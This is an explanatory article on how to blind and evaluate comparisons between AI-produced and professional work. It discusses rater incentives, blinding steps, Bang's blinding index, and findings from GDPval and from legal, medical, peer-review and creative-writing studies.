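The safest basic payment is a fixed fee that covers the time needed to read both works carefully, regardless of which work wins or whether raters agree. A bonus makes sense for finding faults that the organiser can verify. For example, researchers could put a wrong notice deadline in some of the memos and pay raters who find it. Bayesian truth serum might be worth testing on part of a study, but it shouldn't replace blinding.

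Sponsors can reduce the pressure on raters by hiring them through an independent organisation and settling any future contracts before seeing their verdicts. They should also decide in advance which tasks to use, what human baseline to compare against and how to count ties, since these choices can affect the result more than a rater's bonus does.

It also helps to have people with no stake rate some of the same works. Stelmakh and colleagues built a statistical test for self-serving rankings and tried it on their students. In the fourth round, the test detected the cheating every time when it had honest rankings for comparison, but only 1% of the time without them. Outsiders may have different tastes or miss technical errors, so a gap between their ratings and the professionals' wouldn't prove self-interest, but it would be a reason to look more closely at the disputed works.

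A published comparison should state who paid for it, who chose the tasks, how much the raters earned and for what, and whether they could expect more work from the sponsor. Esposito and Zhang similarly call for disclosing the credentials and pay of the experts who write the hardest test questions. They would keep the questions secret while a test is in use so that developers can't tailor models to them.

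Researchers should also ask raters whether they expect AI to affect their own jobs and whether they gain from its adoption. The best time to ask is after the last verdict, because raters would learn from the questions what the study is about.

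## How is a comparison blinded, and how can one tell whether the blinding held?

A file name, a typeface, the order of the works or questions about a rater's job can reveal a study's purpose. The table lists seven steps that guard against such clues and other sources of bias. The steps aren't numbered strictly in the order researchers carry them out, since they have to register the analysis before they collect any verdicts.

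| Step | Bias it reduces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Keep authors and raters apart | Ownership effect, and the researchers' hopes for the result | Excludes some of the best-informed people |
| 2. Remove names and hidden file data | Label effect, and stakes in a particular developer | Edits can improve or damage the work |
| 3. Equalise format and length | Guesses based on appearance, and a preference for longer texts | Can erase a real difference in quality |
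| 4. Randomise the order | Preference for one position, and learning where the AI's work appears | Some extra administration |
| 5. Decide what to tell raters about AI | Hunting for the AI's work | Raters may feel deceived |
| 6. Record all verdicts before asking for guesses | Thinking about authorship while judging | Verdicts can influence the guesses |
| 7. Register the analysis in advance | Choosing whichever analysis gives the hoped-for result | Less freedom to adapt |

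### Separating people and removing names

*Doctor AI?* (Moore, Magnante and colleagues, 2024) applied the first step strictly. It compared ChatGPT 3.5 with clinicians on five questions that older patients and their families often ask. No clinician did more than one of three tasks: writing the questions, answering them and rating the answers. Separating the tasks this way requires many experts, however, and the study had only one rater.

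The first step should cover the researchers as well as the people who produced the works, because researchers often hope for a particular result. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) compared answers by ChatGPT 3.5 and by doctors to questions about medicines. All three raters were also co-authors. The team argued that it needed raters with different levels of experience, and that only people involved in the study could provide this. But outside doctors could have offered the same range without knowing the study's purpose. Mei and colleagues found that 13% of papers that described their raters had used their own authors.

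Removing names means checking both the file's hidden data, which can include the author's name, and the text, where a model may identify itself. Krichevsky and colleagues deleted sentences such as "I am an artificial intelligence". In *Are LLMs Court-Ready?*, Juvekar, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) told models that sat an Indian law exam to write like a candidate and not reveal what they were, but some answers still used phrases such as "In my capacity as a legal AI". Deleting such a phrase hides the source, but graders then score a cleaner answer than a client would have received. Researchers can at least count and report these deletions.

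### Equalising format and length

Raters can prefer a work because it is longer, as the padded peer reviews showed, and they can use its length to guess who wrote it. In the study by Krichevsky and colleagues, the median length was 186 words for ChatGPT's answers and 77 for the doctors'. Moore and colleagues avoided such a gap by asking ChatGPT to match the average length of the clinicians' answers.

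Matching the lengths of human and AI answers can hide a real difference between them. Krichevsky and colleagues counted the absence of irrelevant detail as part of an answer's quality, so cutting ChatGPT's answers to 77 words might have corrected a fault in them. Announcing a common word limit before anyone starts writing distorts the comparison less than trimming finished works, because each author decides what to leave out. But the study then doesn't test whether an author knows how much to write.

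Removing formatting to hide the source of an answer can also remove part of the skill being tested. In *Bye-bye, Bluebook?*, Dahl and Martínez (2026) tested AI models on the *Bluebook*, the standard manual for American legal citations, whose rules cover italics and small capitals. On citations for academic articles, GPT-5.6 Sol in its reasoning mode got 25.3% right, but 64.5% when the researchers ignored typeface. Converting every answer to plain text could therefore have more than doubled the model's score.

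Juvekar and colleagues faced the same problem with an exam paper on drafting court documents. In a pilot, an examiner called Gemini 2.5 Pro's draft "not evaluable" because it lacked required parts and put others in the wrong place. The researchers then left that exam paper out of the comparison. This kept layout from dominating the scores, but it also removed a task on which the model had failed.

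One way to handle the trade-off is to show the original works to one group of raters and versions in a common format to another. Suppose the model's lease memo wins 60% of comparisons in its original layout and 50% in plain text, with no ties. The 10-point difference is the effect of the layout, which includes both its usefulness and the effect of any clue it gave about the author.

### Order, instructions and registration

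Random order protects against a preference for whichever work comes first. It also prevents a rater who recognises the AI's style once from assuming that the AI's work will be in the same position next time. Juvekar and colleagues report that they randomised the order, but their description of the graders' materials lists the AI's script as Script A and the human's as Script B. If every packet followed that pattern, recognising one AI script would have been enough to identify the rest.

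Random order couldn't fix another weakness in their design. Each grader compared three models with the same human script, so repetition could reveal which script was human. Five graders each marked three exam papers, and in 14 of the 15 cases the human script received the same mark in all three comparisons. The graders probably either recognised it or marked it only once. Using a different human work in each pair would prevent this but require more human works.

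Researchers must also decide what to tell raters about AI, since raters who know it is involved will probably look for its work. Moore and colleagues asked their rater to pick out the AI's answer to each question. If that request came with the rating form, it gave the rater a reason to look for the AI's answers while judging.

Not telling raters about the AI raises an ethical problem, because they may reasonably object when they learn afterwards that they spent a day marking a machine's work. A compromise is to state in the consent form that some of the works may come from an AI, without saying how many, and to explain the rest after the last verdict. Including some pairs of two human works also makes the AI's work harder to identify, but if 100 of 500 pairs are like this, only 400 verdicts count towards the win rate.

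Researchers should ask raters about authorship only after they have finished every comparison. A rater who has to guess the source after the first pair will probably be thinking about it while reading the second.

Researchers limit their own influence by registering, before they collect any verdicts, how they will count ties, which verdicts they will exclude and which result is the main one. Dahl and Martínez registered a plan to use the most advanced reasoning model available, then OpenAI's o3. OpenAI retired o3 during the study, so they had to use GPT-5 for one exam. A registered plan can go out of date within months, but readers can see where the researchers departed from it.

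### When raters recognise the AI

Krichevsky and colleagues used 70 consecutive questions that a drug information centre at a German hospital received between June and October 2023. Three doctors, with 1, 4 and 23 years of experience, saw each question with ChatGPT's answer and the centre's answer in random order, and could not call a tie. They preferred the centre's answer in 69, 68 and 70 cases, so ChatGPT won 3 of the 210 comparisons (1.4%). They also correctly identified ChatGPT's answer in 69, 70 and 70 cases.

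The study was not blind in practice, but its main result is probably still right. The median score for quality of information was 5 out of 5 for the centre's answers and 2 for ChatGPT's. That gap is about six times the label effect that Harasta and colleagues found for correctness among lawyers and law students. ChatGPT also made errors that anyone could check, such as describing an insulin as a painkiller.

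The smaller differences are less reliable. For language, two of the raters gave the centre's answers a median score one point higher than the AI's, and the third gave both the same median. An expectation that the AI would be worse could explain much of a gap that small. The raters' nearly perfect agreement on which answers were better doesn't rule this out.

The study's comparison of serious errors had a different flaw, because one investigator chose the three worst errors in the centre's answers and another chose the three worst in ChatGPT's. If one investigator was stricter, that would look like a difference between doctors and ChatGPT.

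In the study by Moore and colleagues, the rater identified ChatGPT's answer for four of the five questions, despite the matched lengths and random order. Each question had one answer from ChatGPT and three from clinicians, so random guessing would do that well less than 2% of the time. The rater thought that one of ChatGPT's answers contained "internet information" and too much extra content. Another seemed more general than the clinicians' answers, and a third focused on online resources that patients might find hard to use.

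Some of the clues that identify an AI's work are also faults in it. If patients can't use its advice, for example, researchers can't hide that without improving the advice. Complete blinding is therefore impossible when the quality of the AI's work reveals its source.

The rater recognised ChatGPT as the source but still gave its answers the highest average score, 4.6 out of 5, compared with 3.9 to 4.3 for the three clinicians. The rater may have judged fairly, or may have marked ChatGPT down from an even higher score. Five questions scored by one rater are too little evidence to tell which.

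Juvekar and colleagues tested newer models on the exam that qualifies lawyers to file cases in India's Supreme Court. Five lawyers with this qualification marked the top candidate's script from 2023 alongside scripts by Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Gemma 3 27B, without being told which was which. Gemini did best of the three models, but all five graders scored it 9 to 50 marks lower than the top candidate overall. Three of them gave it a higher mark than the candidate on the ethics paper.

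The researchers state that the graders couldn't tell human and AI scripts apart, but also report that style often led graders to comment that a script might be AI-generated. Graders complained about an "AI-sounding" rhythm, broad introductions and long, general paragraphs. The researchers don't report asking graders to guess the source of each script, so there is no way to tell whether the grader who saw a gap of 50 marks was more suspicious than the one who saw a gap of 9.

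### One AI script among many applicants

Dahl and Martínez found a setting in which the AI was harder to spot. American law reviews, which law students edit, choose many of their editors through a competition that tests citation format. In 2025, six leading reviews agreed to let an AI model take their exam, and five returned scores. The researchers copied the model's answers by hand into the applicants' format, usually a Word document with tracked changes. Where possible, the journals then marked the AI's script blind, alongside the applicants' scripts.

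The four schools that gave the number of applicants had between 85 and 291 each. A grader would have had to pick out one script among many, which is much harder than choosing between two. The graders also used a fixed scoring guide, which left less room for taste than asking them which answer was better. At four of the five schools, the model scored below every successful applicant, and at the fifth it beat only one of them.

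The blinding was incomplete. Two schools had already finished marking their applicants, so they graded the AI's script knowing what it was. The researchers don't report which schools these were or whether graders elsewhere recognised the AI. Its trouble with italics and small capitals could have revealed which script was the AI's. Each school also graded only one AI script, so an unusually bad answer could have lowered the model's rank considerably.

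A test without raters supports the same conclusion. The researchers gave six AI models from 2026 914 citation tasks, and a program checked each answer against the correct citation. The models got 42.6% right on average, and the best, Claude Opus 5, got 51.3%. Prejudice against AI can't have lowered those scores, but the test had no human baseline.

### Bang's blinding index

Researchers can test whether blinding held by asking people to guess the source. In medicine, they often summarise the guesses with an index that the statistician Heejung Bang and colleagues proposed in 2004:

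blinding index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all responses

Suppose 100 people read the model's lease memo and say who they think wrote it. If 60 correctly say an AI, 25 say a lawyer and 15 are unsure, the index is

(60 − 25) / 100 = 0.35

The index runs from −1, when everyone guesses wrong, to 1, when everyone guesses right. A value of 0 means right and wrong guesses balance, as they would on average if everyone guessed at random. We would expect an index of 0.35 if, out of 100 people, 35 recognised the AI, 50 guessed at random and 15 said they didn't know.

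*Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025) lists 0.2 and 0.3 as rough upper limits for successful blinding. The memo's index is above both. But with 100 people, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.18 to 0.52, so the true value could be just below 0.2. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues consider the index and its interval more informative than a pass or fail.

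The three raters in the study by Krichevsky and colleagues would score 0.97, 1 and 1. For the rater in *Doctor AI?*, the formula gives 0.6, but this understates how well the rater did, because random guessing averages zero only when there are two possible answers. With four, a random guesser would be right a quarter of the time and score −0.5 on average.

AI work isn't always so easy to recognise. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues calculated the index for a 2023 trial in which cardiologists reviewed initial interpretations by an AI or by sonographers (ultrasound specialists). It was 0.07 for the AI's work and 0.09 for the sonographers', and more than 40% of the responses were "don't know". Interpreting a scan probably leaves less room for a recognisable style than writing prose.

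Researchers calculate the index separately for each source, so a trial has two values. These can be confusing when people lean towards one answer. If people call 80% of memos human, regardless of who wrote them, the index is 0.6 for the lawyers' memos and −0.6 for the AI's, even though nobody can tell them apart.

*A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* gives data from an acupuncture trial. Among patients who received real acupuncture, 33 thought it was real and 11 thought it was a sham. Among those who received the sham, 36 thought it was real and 9 thought it was a sham. This means 75% of the first group and 80% of the second believed they had received real acupuncture, so their guesses hardly depended on the treatment. Bang's index is 0.5 for the first group and −0.6 for the second. Taken separately, these values look like failed blinding, but their sum, −0.1, correctly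 suggests that the blinding held. In a pairwise comparison, one value is enough if people know that exactly one of the works is the AI's, because a guess about one work is also a guess about the other.

*New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes of Imperfectly Blinded Controlled Clinical Trials* describes the concern that people may answer "don't know" out of caution when they do have an opinion. If the 15 unsure readers of the lease memo leaned the same way as the others, the index would be 0.41. Researchers can check by asking unsure people for their best guess. In a 1994 statin trial that Muñoz Laguna and colleagues reanalysed, 246 unsure participants guessed when the researchers asked again, and 124 were right, almost exactly half, which suggests that they really didn't know.

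### Why guesses made after rating mislead

The index measures how often people guess right, but not how they reach their guesses. Raters who infer a memo's author from how much they liked it can raise or lower the index, even if they can't recognise AI prose. If they prefer the model's memo in 70 of 100 pairs, the index will be −0.4 if they always credit the memo they prefer to the lawyer, and 0.4 if they always credit it to the model. Their verdicts are equally fair in both cases, provided that they think about authorship only after judging.

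Guesses based on quality can also hide a failure of blinding. Suppose raters recognise the AI's style in 40 of the 100 pairs and, in the other 60, guess that the lawyer wrote the better memo. If the model's memo is better in 70% of those 60, they will guess wrong in 42 and right in 18. With the 40 they recognised, that makes 58 right and 42 wrong, for an index of 0.16. The study would meet the stricter limit even though raters knew the source in 40 pairs.

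To test the blinding, researchers can recruit a separate panel of people similar to the raters, who read the same works and only guess who wrote them. This is better than asking the raters to guess before they give their verdicts, which makes them think about authorship while they judge. The panel members have no verdicts of their own to explain, and their guesses can't affect the ratings. Researchers can also run the panel before the main study, ask which clues its members relied on, and remove those that have nothing to do with quality.

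A panel requires more experts, and its members may still base their guesses on a memo's quality. They will also probably recognise more AI works than the raters do, because they are looking for signs of AI while the raters are thinking about the lease. Their guesses therefore show how recognisable the works are, but not what the raters believed.

The panel can still help researchers interpret the verdicts. Suppose the model's memo wins 52% of the pairs in which the panel couldn't identify it and 38% of those in which it could, with no ties. Prejudice may explain the lower figure, but the memos that are easiest to recognise may also be worse, like the advice that pointed older patients to websites they might struggle to use. In that case, treating the whole 14-point gap as bias would overcorrect the result.

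### What studies report about their raters

Readers often can't check whether a study took these steps. Mei and colleagues examined 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025 in which people judged longer computer-generated texts. They checked whether each paper gave any information on 20 aspects of its method. The median paper covered 7, and none covered all 20. Some 23% of the papers didn't report the number of raters, 54% gave no figure for inter-rater agreement, and 71% gave no information on pay. None used a statistical calculation to decide how many works the raters should judge.

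Mei and colleagues checked papers against a list of 20 items and gave credit for any mention of a topic, however brief. Some items don't apply to every study, but the researchers expected most papers to cover 15 or 16. The list has no item on blinding, so even a paper that covered everything on it could leave readers unsure whether the raters knew who wrote what.

Many AI tests don't include a human baseline. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of papers on benchmarks for language models, found a human baseline in 146 papers and none in 305.

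The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* is more demanding. When people grade an AI's answers, developers should state whether the grading was blind, how many people graded each answer and how they settled disagreements. If there is a human baseline, developers should report the human scores with a measure of uncertainty and explain any differences between the human and AI versions of the test. They should also describe what tools people could use, what motivated them to do well and how long they spent on a typical question. Poorly motivated or rushed participants make the AI look better by comparison, and blinding the raters can't correct that. Developers without a human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison.

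Because STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, a developer who reports that the graders knew the source satisfies the item on blinding as well as one who hid the source from them. The item also doesn't require evidence that the blinding held. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three leading developers' reports from spring 2025 with STREAM. The reports included many of the recommended details inconsistently, and all three omitted a few.

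STREAM refers developers to a 2025 checklist for human baseline studies by Wei and colleagues, and also cites them for the advice to calculate in advance how many participants a baseline needs. A report on a blinded comparison should also state what the raters knew about the AI's involvement and whether any of them had helped to write the works or the paper. If a separate panel guessed the sources, the report should give the panel's blinding index and confidence interval.

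## What have comparisons judged by professionals found?

When professionals judged work without source labels, the AI's win rate ranged from 1.4% in the German study of drug information to 87% in a study of peer reviews, so neither side wins consistently when the source is hidden. The studies also differ in the kind of work, the AI model and the human baseline, any of which could affect the results more than the blinding does.

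### Work that takes hours

GDPval covers the widest range of professional work. Patwardhan and colleagues collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations and published results for 220 of them, five from each occupation. Professionals based each task on their real work and supplied a finished product, such as a spreadsheet or slide deck, as the human baseline. The average task would take an expert about seven hours.

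OpenAI recruited other professionals from the same occupations to judge the results. They received the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled works, then ranked the works and gave detailed reasons. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Every model did each task three times, and three people judged each version, so each model went through 1,980 comparisons.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. Because the 1,980 comparisons reuse the same 220 tasks, the margin of error could be as large as 7 points either way, so the true figure could be above or below 50%. The paper also states that models equalled or beat the experts in "just over half the tasks", which is hard to reconcile with 47.6% for the best model.

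OpenAI also trained an AI grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% agreement between two experts. The researchers still recommend human experts for grading.

In a footnote, Patwardhan and colleagues warn that the professionals may have recognised some of the models. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. Broken files could have been another clue. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had glaring formatting errors. A rater who had seen a few of these could probably recognise the next one. Marking the files down isn't necessarily bias, though, because a client would mind the black squares too.

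Appearance influenced the verdicts. GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy, but Claude Opus 4.1, which did especially well on formatting and slide layout, came first. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its work and inspect its layouts, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Some of that gain may have come from fewer mistakes, since the instructions also covered correctness.

Newer models have won or tied more than half of their comparisons with industry experts on the test that Patwardhan and colleagues designed. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking had reached 70.9% by December 2025, and the best model in updated results reached roughly 74%. These results still came from pairwise comparisons with professionals' work.

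Less evidence is available for the models of late 2026. As of late October 2026, OpenAI had published no GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) adapted the GDPval tasks for its own benchmark, on which GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Elo ratings are calculated from pairwise results, and on the usual scale a 45-point lead means winning about 56% of comparisons. This gap doesn't measure how either model compares with professionals.

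A test by Epoch AI was less favourable to the models than GDPval. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and four other models on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by contrast, advertises professional outputs "that match industry standards". Epoch's result is compatible with a win rate above 50%. A memo can be better than the one a particular lawyer wrote and still not be good enough to send to a client, and an organisation's own tasks may depend on knowledge that a self-contained test leaves out. GDPval gives the model the full context in the prompt, which is rare in an office.

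### Short answers to questions

AI models have had some of their clearest wins on answers of a few paragraphs. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (2026), Alejandro Salinas, Julian Nyarko and colleagues asked 16 American law professors to write 40 questions that contract law students might ask a teacher. The professors answered the questions, then judged each other's answers and answers by AI systems without knowing which were which. AI won 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons, according to Stanford Law School's announcement, *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, which doesn't mention ties. ABA Journal's *Artificial intelligence is better tutor than law profs, new study finds* names the AI systems as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a tool that answers from documents the user supplies.

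The researchers adjusted the AI answers to match the human ones in length and structure, so they are unlikely to have won because they were longer or used tidy lists. The adjustment also made the AI answers harder to recognise, though the raters presumably knew that some answers came from an AI.

The professors had a stake in the result, since preferring the AI's answers meant judging that software explains their subject better than their colleagues do. If they guessed the source and voted out of loyalty, the 75% figure understates the AI's lead. They also flagged 3.5% of AI answers as likely to mislead or confuse students, compared with 12% of their peers' answers. A bias towards the AI's fluent style would probably not explain the lower rate for AI answers, unless the fluency also hid errors from the professors.

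The AI systems' 75% win rate was against the professors as a group. They did about as well as the best professor in the study, so their win rate against that professor would presumably have been near 50%. Only 16 raters took part, giving more than 180 verdicts each on average, so a taste they shared would affect thousands of verdicts. The professors also judged the answers rather than what students learned from them, a limit that Nyarko acknowledges.

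Doctors preferred AI answers by an even wider margin in a Japanese study, but format may explain much of the preference. In *A No-Code, Guideline-Based Custom GPT Outperforms Cardiologists in Response Quality*, Fujiki, Kodera and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 the Japanese guidelines on cardiac amyloidosis, a disease in which abnormal proteins build up in the heart. Ten doctors who weren't heart specialists wrote 71 questions about the disease. Five cardiologists divided the questions among themselves and could use guidelines and research papers, but not generative AI, to answer them.

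The ten doctors and three other cardiologists then chose the better answer to each question, with no ties allowed. The ten doctors preferred the AI's answer in 81.1% of their 710 verdicts, and the three cardiologists preferred it in 83.6% of their 213. The cardiologists also gave the AI's answers a median of 4 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 3 for the human answers.

None of the raters had been told that an AI was involved, which is stronger blinding than most of these studies used. Fujiki and colleagues acknowledge that raters may have worked it out anyway. The AI's answers were much longer, and 84.5% of them contained a bulleted or numbered list, compared with 4.2% of the cardiologists' answers. If lists appeared independently in the two answers to a question, a rater who read neither answer but always picked the one with a list, choosing at random when both or neither had one, would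 have chosen the AI about 90% of the time.

Real raters weren't so mechanical, and one of the ten doctors chose the AI only 31% of the time. But the arithmetic shows that a liking for lists could have produced the whole result. A busy doctor may have good reasons to like lists, but the study can't separate their effect from that of the medical content, as Salinas and colleagues could by matching the structure of the answers. The researchers also didn't check the answers systematically for dangerous errors. When they later asked about two newer drugs, the system named the wrong clinical trial for one of them. The study came out in July 2026, but the underlying model dates from November 2023, so the results provide little evidence about current systems.

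Brooks, Blankson and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses*, used a much weaker human baseline. They took patients' questions and doctors' answers from a Reddit forum where verified doctors give free advice, and gave the same questions to GPT-4.0 and Meta AI. Between March and May 2025, 52 doctors from several regions of the world each ranked three anonymous answers to each of three questions. GPT-4.0's answer ranked above the doctor's in 78% of 150 comparisons. Raters had to rank the answers first, second and third, so there shouldn't have been any ties.

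The invitation email told the doctors who ranked the answers that the study compared physicians with AI systems. They therefore knew what to look for, and a liking or dislike of AI could have affected their rankings. The bigger problem is that the physicians had typed their answers as forum posts for strangers, perhaps between patients and certainly without expecting a panel of colleagues to grade them. Beating such answers doesn't show that GPT-4.0 would beat the same physicians if they had time, pay and a reason to be thorough. The Swedish study of advice columns had a similar weakness, though its columnists were at least writing for publication.

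Brooks and colleagues also break the results down by region, but the figures for Europe and for the Americas outside North America come from one doctor each.

### Reviews of research papers

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, tried to avoid this problem by using unusually good human reviews. These came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on draft papers before the author submits them to a journal. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their review high or very high. The study covered 124 manuscripts and 134 human reviews, collected between 2019 and 2026.

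Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed every manuscript twice, once with only the instructions given to the human reviewers and once with web search and a prompt written for the task. GPT-5.5 then compared the AI and human reviews in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times. The web-search version of the AI review won in 132 of the 134 pairs, and in the other two GPT-5.5's choice changed with the order, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026).

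Much less evidence comes from human judges. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, describes how three former editors of leading journals each judged ten pairs of reviews in a blinded side-by-side display. They chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements, or 87%. According to Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, the editors didn't know that either review came from an AI.

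Thirty judgements of ten pairs provide less information than one judgement each of thirty pairs. If the editors had always agreed, they would have supplied only ten independent results, and nine wins out of ten is compatible with a true win rate from about 56% to nearly 100%. The AI would still win more often than not, but its margin could be modest.

A more serious weakness is that the editors hadn't read the manuscripts. They could judge whether a review was clear, thorough and constructive, but often couldn't have known whether its criticisms were true. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, also reports the objection that the editors were probably not specialists in the papers' subjects. Such raters may rely on how a review reads, and the experiment with padded reviews at NeurIPS showed that extra words can easily impress raters.

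King and Worthington checked for some of this. Turner reports that the AI reviews kept their lead when the comparison included only reviews of similar length, and also when the researchers rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. Those checks presumably concern the AI grader's verdicts, because ten pairs are too few to divide up by length. A separate audit compared the reviews' claims with the manuscripts. According to EconoTimes, it found errors in 57 of 1,039 assessments of AI claims (5.5%) and 152 of 956 assessments of human claims (15.9%). If that audit is right, the editors weren't simply favoring polished but inaccurate reviews.

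Erz also objects that nearly all the papers were quantitative and that an AI model had produced the categories for comparing the reviews. The narrow range of papers limits how far the result applies. The categories matter less for the headline figure, because GPT-5.5 made its overall choice from the two reviews alone. King directs the institute that runs rapidPeer, and both researchers disclosed their role in the service. That stake should have made them reluctant to find that an AI could replace rapidPeer's reviewers, although researchers also gain from striking results.

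King and Worthington cite two 2026 comparisons from real journals, and human reviewers did better in one of them. For 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, a medical journal, human reviewers raised more detailed and more varied points than ChatGPT. For 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two blinded editors rated reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria.

The 45 scientists in the study by Kim and colleagues had read the papers and worked in the relevant subfields, but they knew which reviews came from AI. They spent 469 hours assessing the reviews. They judged 92.3% of the criticisms by each paper's top-rated human reviewer to be correct, compared with 86.2% for GPT-5.2, 83.7% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 81.9% for Gemini 3.0 Pro. But they rated the AI models' criticisms as more significant. On a scale from 0 to 2, GPT-5.2's correct criticisms averaged 1.61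 and the top-rated human's averaged 1.39.

The models' advantage was in significance, the part of the judgement on which the scientists agreed least and which therefore depends most on taste. Two scientists who rated the same criticism agreed on its correctness 85.8% of the time, but agreed on its significance, rated on three levels, only 59.9% of the time.

The scientists' comments suggest what King and Worthington's editors could have missed. The most common complaint, made in 54 comments, was that an AI had criticised normal practice in the field. In one case, GPT-5.2 faulted a particle physics paper for not publishing details that physicists at CERN keep within the collaboration. In another 37 comments, scientists pointed out that an AI had called something missing when it was in the paper, a mistake that a reader can't catch from the review alone.

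The two studies seem to disagree about whether AI or human reviewers make more errors, but the choice of human baseline may explain some of this. In the study by Kim and colleagues, 7.7% of the top-rated reviewers' criticisms were incorrect, compared with 20.9% of the lowest-rated reviewers'. The paid reviewers' error rate of 15.9% falls between these. Claude Opus 4.8 is also newer than any model the scientists rated. The error rates aren't strictly comparable because the scientists judged whole criticisms and the audit judged individual claims.

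### Prose by trained writers

Raters can check little in literary writing, so their taste matters even more. In the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, trained writers and AI models imitated 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. The writers then chose between unlabelled passages shown in random order, and never judged their own.

The paper reports the results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. If the AI wins a share p of the pairs, its odds of being chosen divided by the human's are

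(p / (1 − p))²

so the ratio of 0.13 for passages from ordinary prompts corresponds to a win rate of about 26%. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on an author's complete works, the ratio was 1.87 and the win rate 58%. Ties weren't possible in either case. The fine-tuned model did better still at matching the author's style, with a win rate of 74%.

The raters, the writers' passages and the blinding procedure were the same in both conditions, so the 32-point rise must come from the change in the AI's text. The fine-tuned passages may have won because they were better written, or partly because the raters no longer recognised them as AI work. A program for detecting AI writing flagged 97% of the passages from ordinary prompts but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models.

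Among passages from ordinary prompts, trained writers were less likely to choose those that the detector scored as more AI-like. A set of stylistic features, mainly the density of clichés, accounted statistically for 16.4% of that relationship, and clichés are a real fault. The rest could reflect other faults or a dislike of anything that sounded like AI. College-educated general readers showed no such aversion, though they may have been worse at noticing the signs. Asking a separate panel of writers to guess the source of each passage would have helped to distinguish these explanations, since a detector's score doesn't show whether a person would take the passage for AI writing.

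The trained writers also had a professional stake in the outcome, yet they preferred the fine-tuned AI's writing to that of their fellow writers. Any loyalty they felt wasn't enough to decide the result when the source was well hidden.

### Does blinding explain the differences?

In peer review, the editors who didn't know that an AI was involved chose its review 87% of the time. The scientists who knew rated GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the human one in only 48.6% of judgements, even with ties counted in the AI's favour. Blinding wasn't the only difference between the two comparisons, so it may not explain the whole gap of nearly 40 percentage points.

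But the scientists compared GPT-5.2 with the top-rated human reviewer of each paper, usually out of about three. The figure rose to 73.4% when they compared it with the lowest-rated reviewer. Gemini 3.0 Pro reached only 30.3% against the top-rated reviewer. The scientists knew the source in all these comparisons, so differences in blinding can't explain the 25-point gap between reviewers or the 18-point gap between models. Authors and committee members at AAAI-26 also rated labelled AI reviews well, which is further evidence that people who know the source don't always side with the human.

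Two studies of legal work hid the source of the answers but reached different results. In one, law professors preferred answers from AI systems, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, to those of their colleagues. In the other, all five lawyers who marked the Indian bar exam rated the same model below the top human candidate. The exam required longer answers under local rules, and it compared the model with the year's best script rather than a typical professor's work. Either difference could reverse a result even if raters felt the same way about AI.

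The medical studies suggest the same. The German doctors recognised ChatGPT 3.5 almost every time and almost never preferred it. The Japanese doctors could probably have recognised GPT-4 from its lists, yet they chose it in more than four out of five verdicts. GPT-4 was a stronger model and had the relevant guidelines, and it was compared with a single cardiologist rather than a specialised drug information centre. GDPval shows the effect of the model more directly, because its procedure stayed much the same while the best score, counting ties, rose from 47.6% to roughly 74%.

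The model, the task and the human baseline explain the large differences between these studies better than blinding does. Blinding could still matter, because a bias of 5 or 10 points could decide whether a model appears to be ahead of professionals or behind them, yet would be nearly invisible among differences this large. Measuring that bias would take a study that changes only what the raters know. The Israeli comparison came closest, but it had only five raters.

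The table gives the main results. Unless it states otherwise, a percentage is the share of comparisons that the AI won.

| Study | AI and human baseline | What raters knew | Result for the AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 against experienced professionals | No labels, but some recognisable styles | 47.6%, ties included | Only 220 tasks, with full context supplied |
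| Stanford Law School, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM against law professors | No labels; length and structure matched | 75%, treatment of ties not stated | 16 raters; the best professor did as well as the AI |
| Fujiki and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-4 with guidelines against cardiologists | Not told that an AI was involved | 81.1% and 83.6%, no ties | AI answers longer and full of lists |
| Brooks and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-4.0 against doctors' Reddit posts | No labels, but told the study's topic | 78%, no ties expected | Weak human baseline |
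| King and Worthington, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 against paid reviewers | Not told that an AI was involved | 87% (26 of 30 judgements) | Ten pairs; editors hadn't read the papers |
| Kim and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-5.2 against the top-rated journal reviewer | Knew which reviews were AI | 48.6%, ties included | No blinding |
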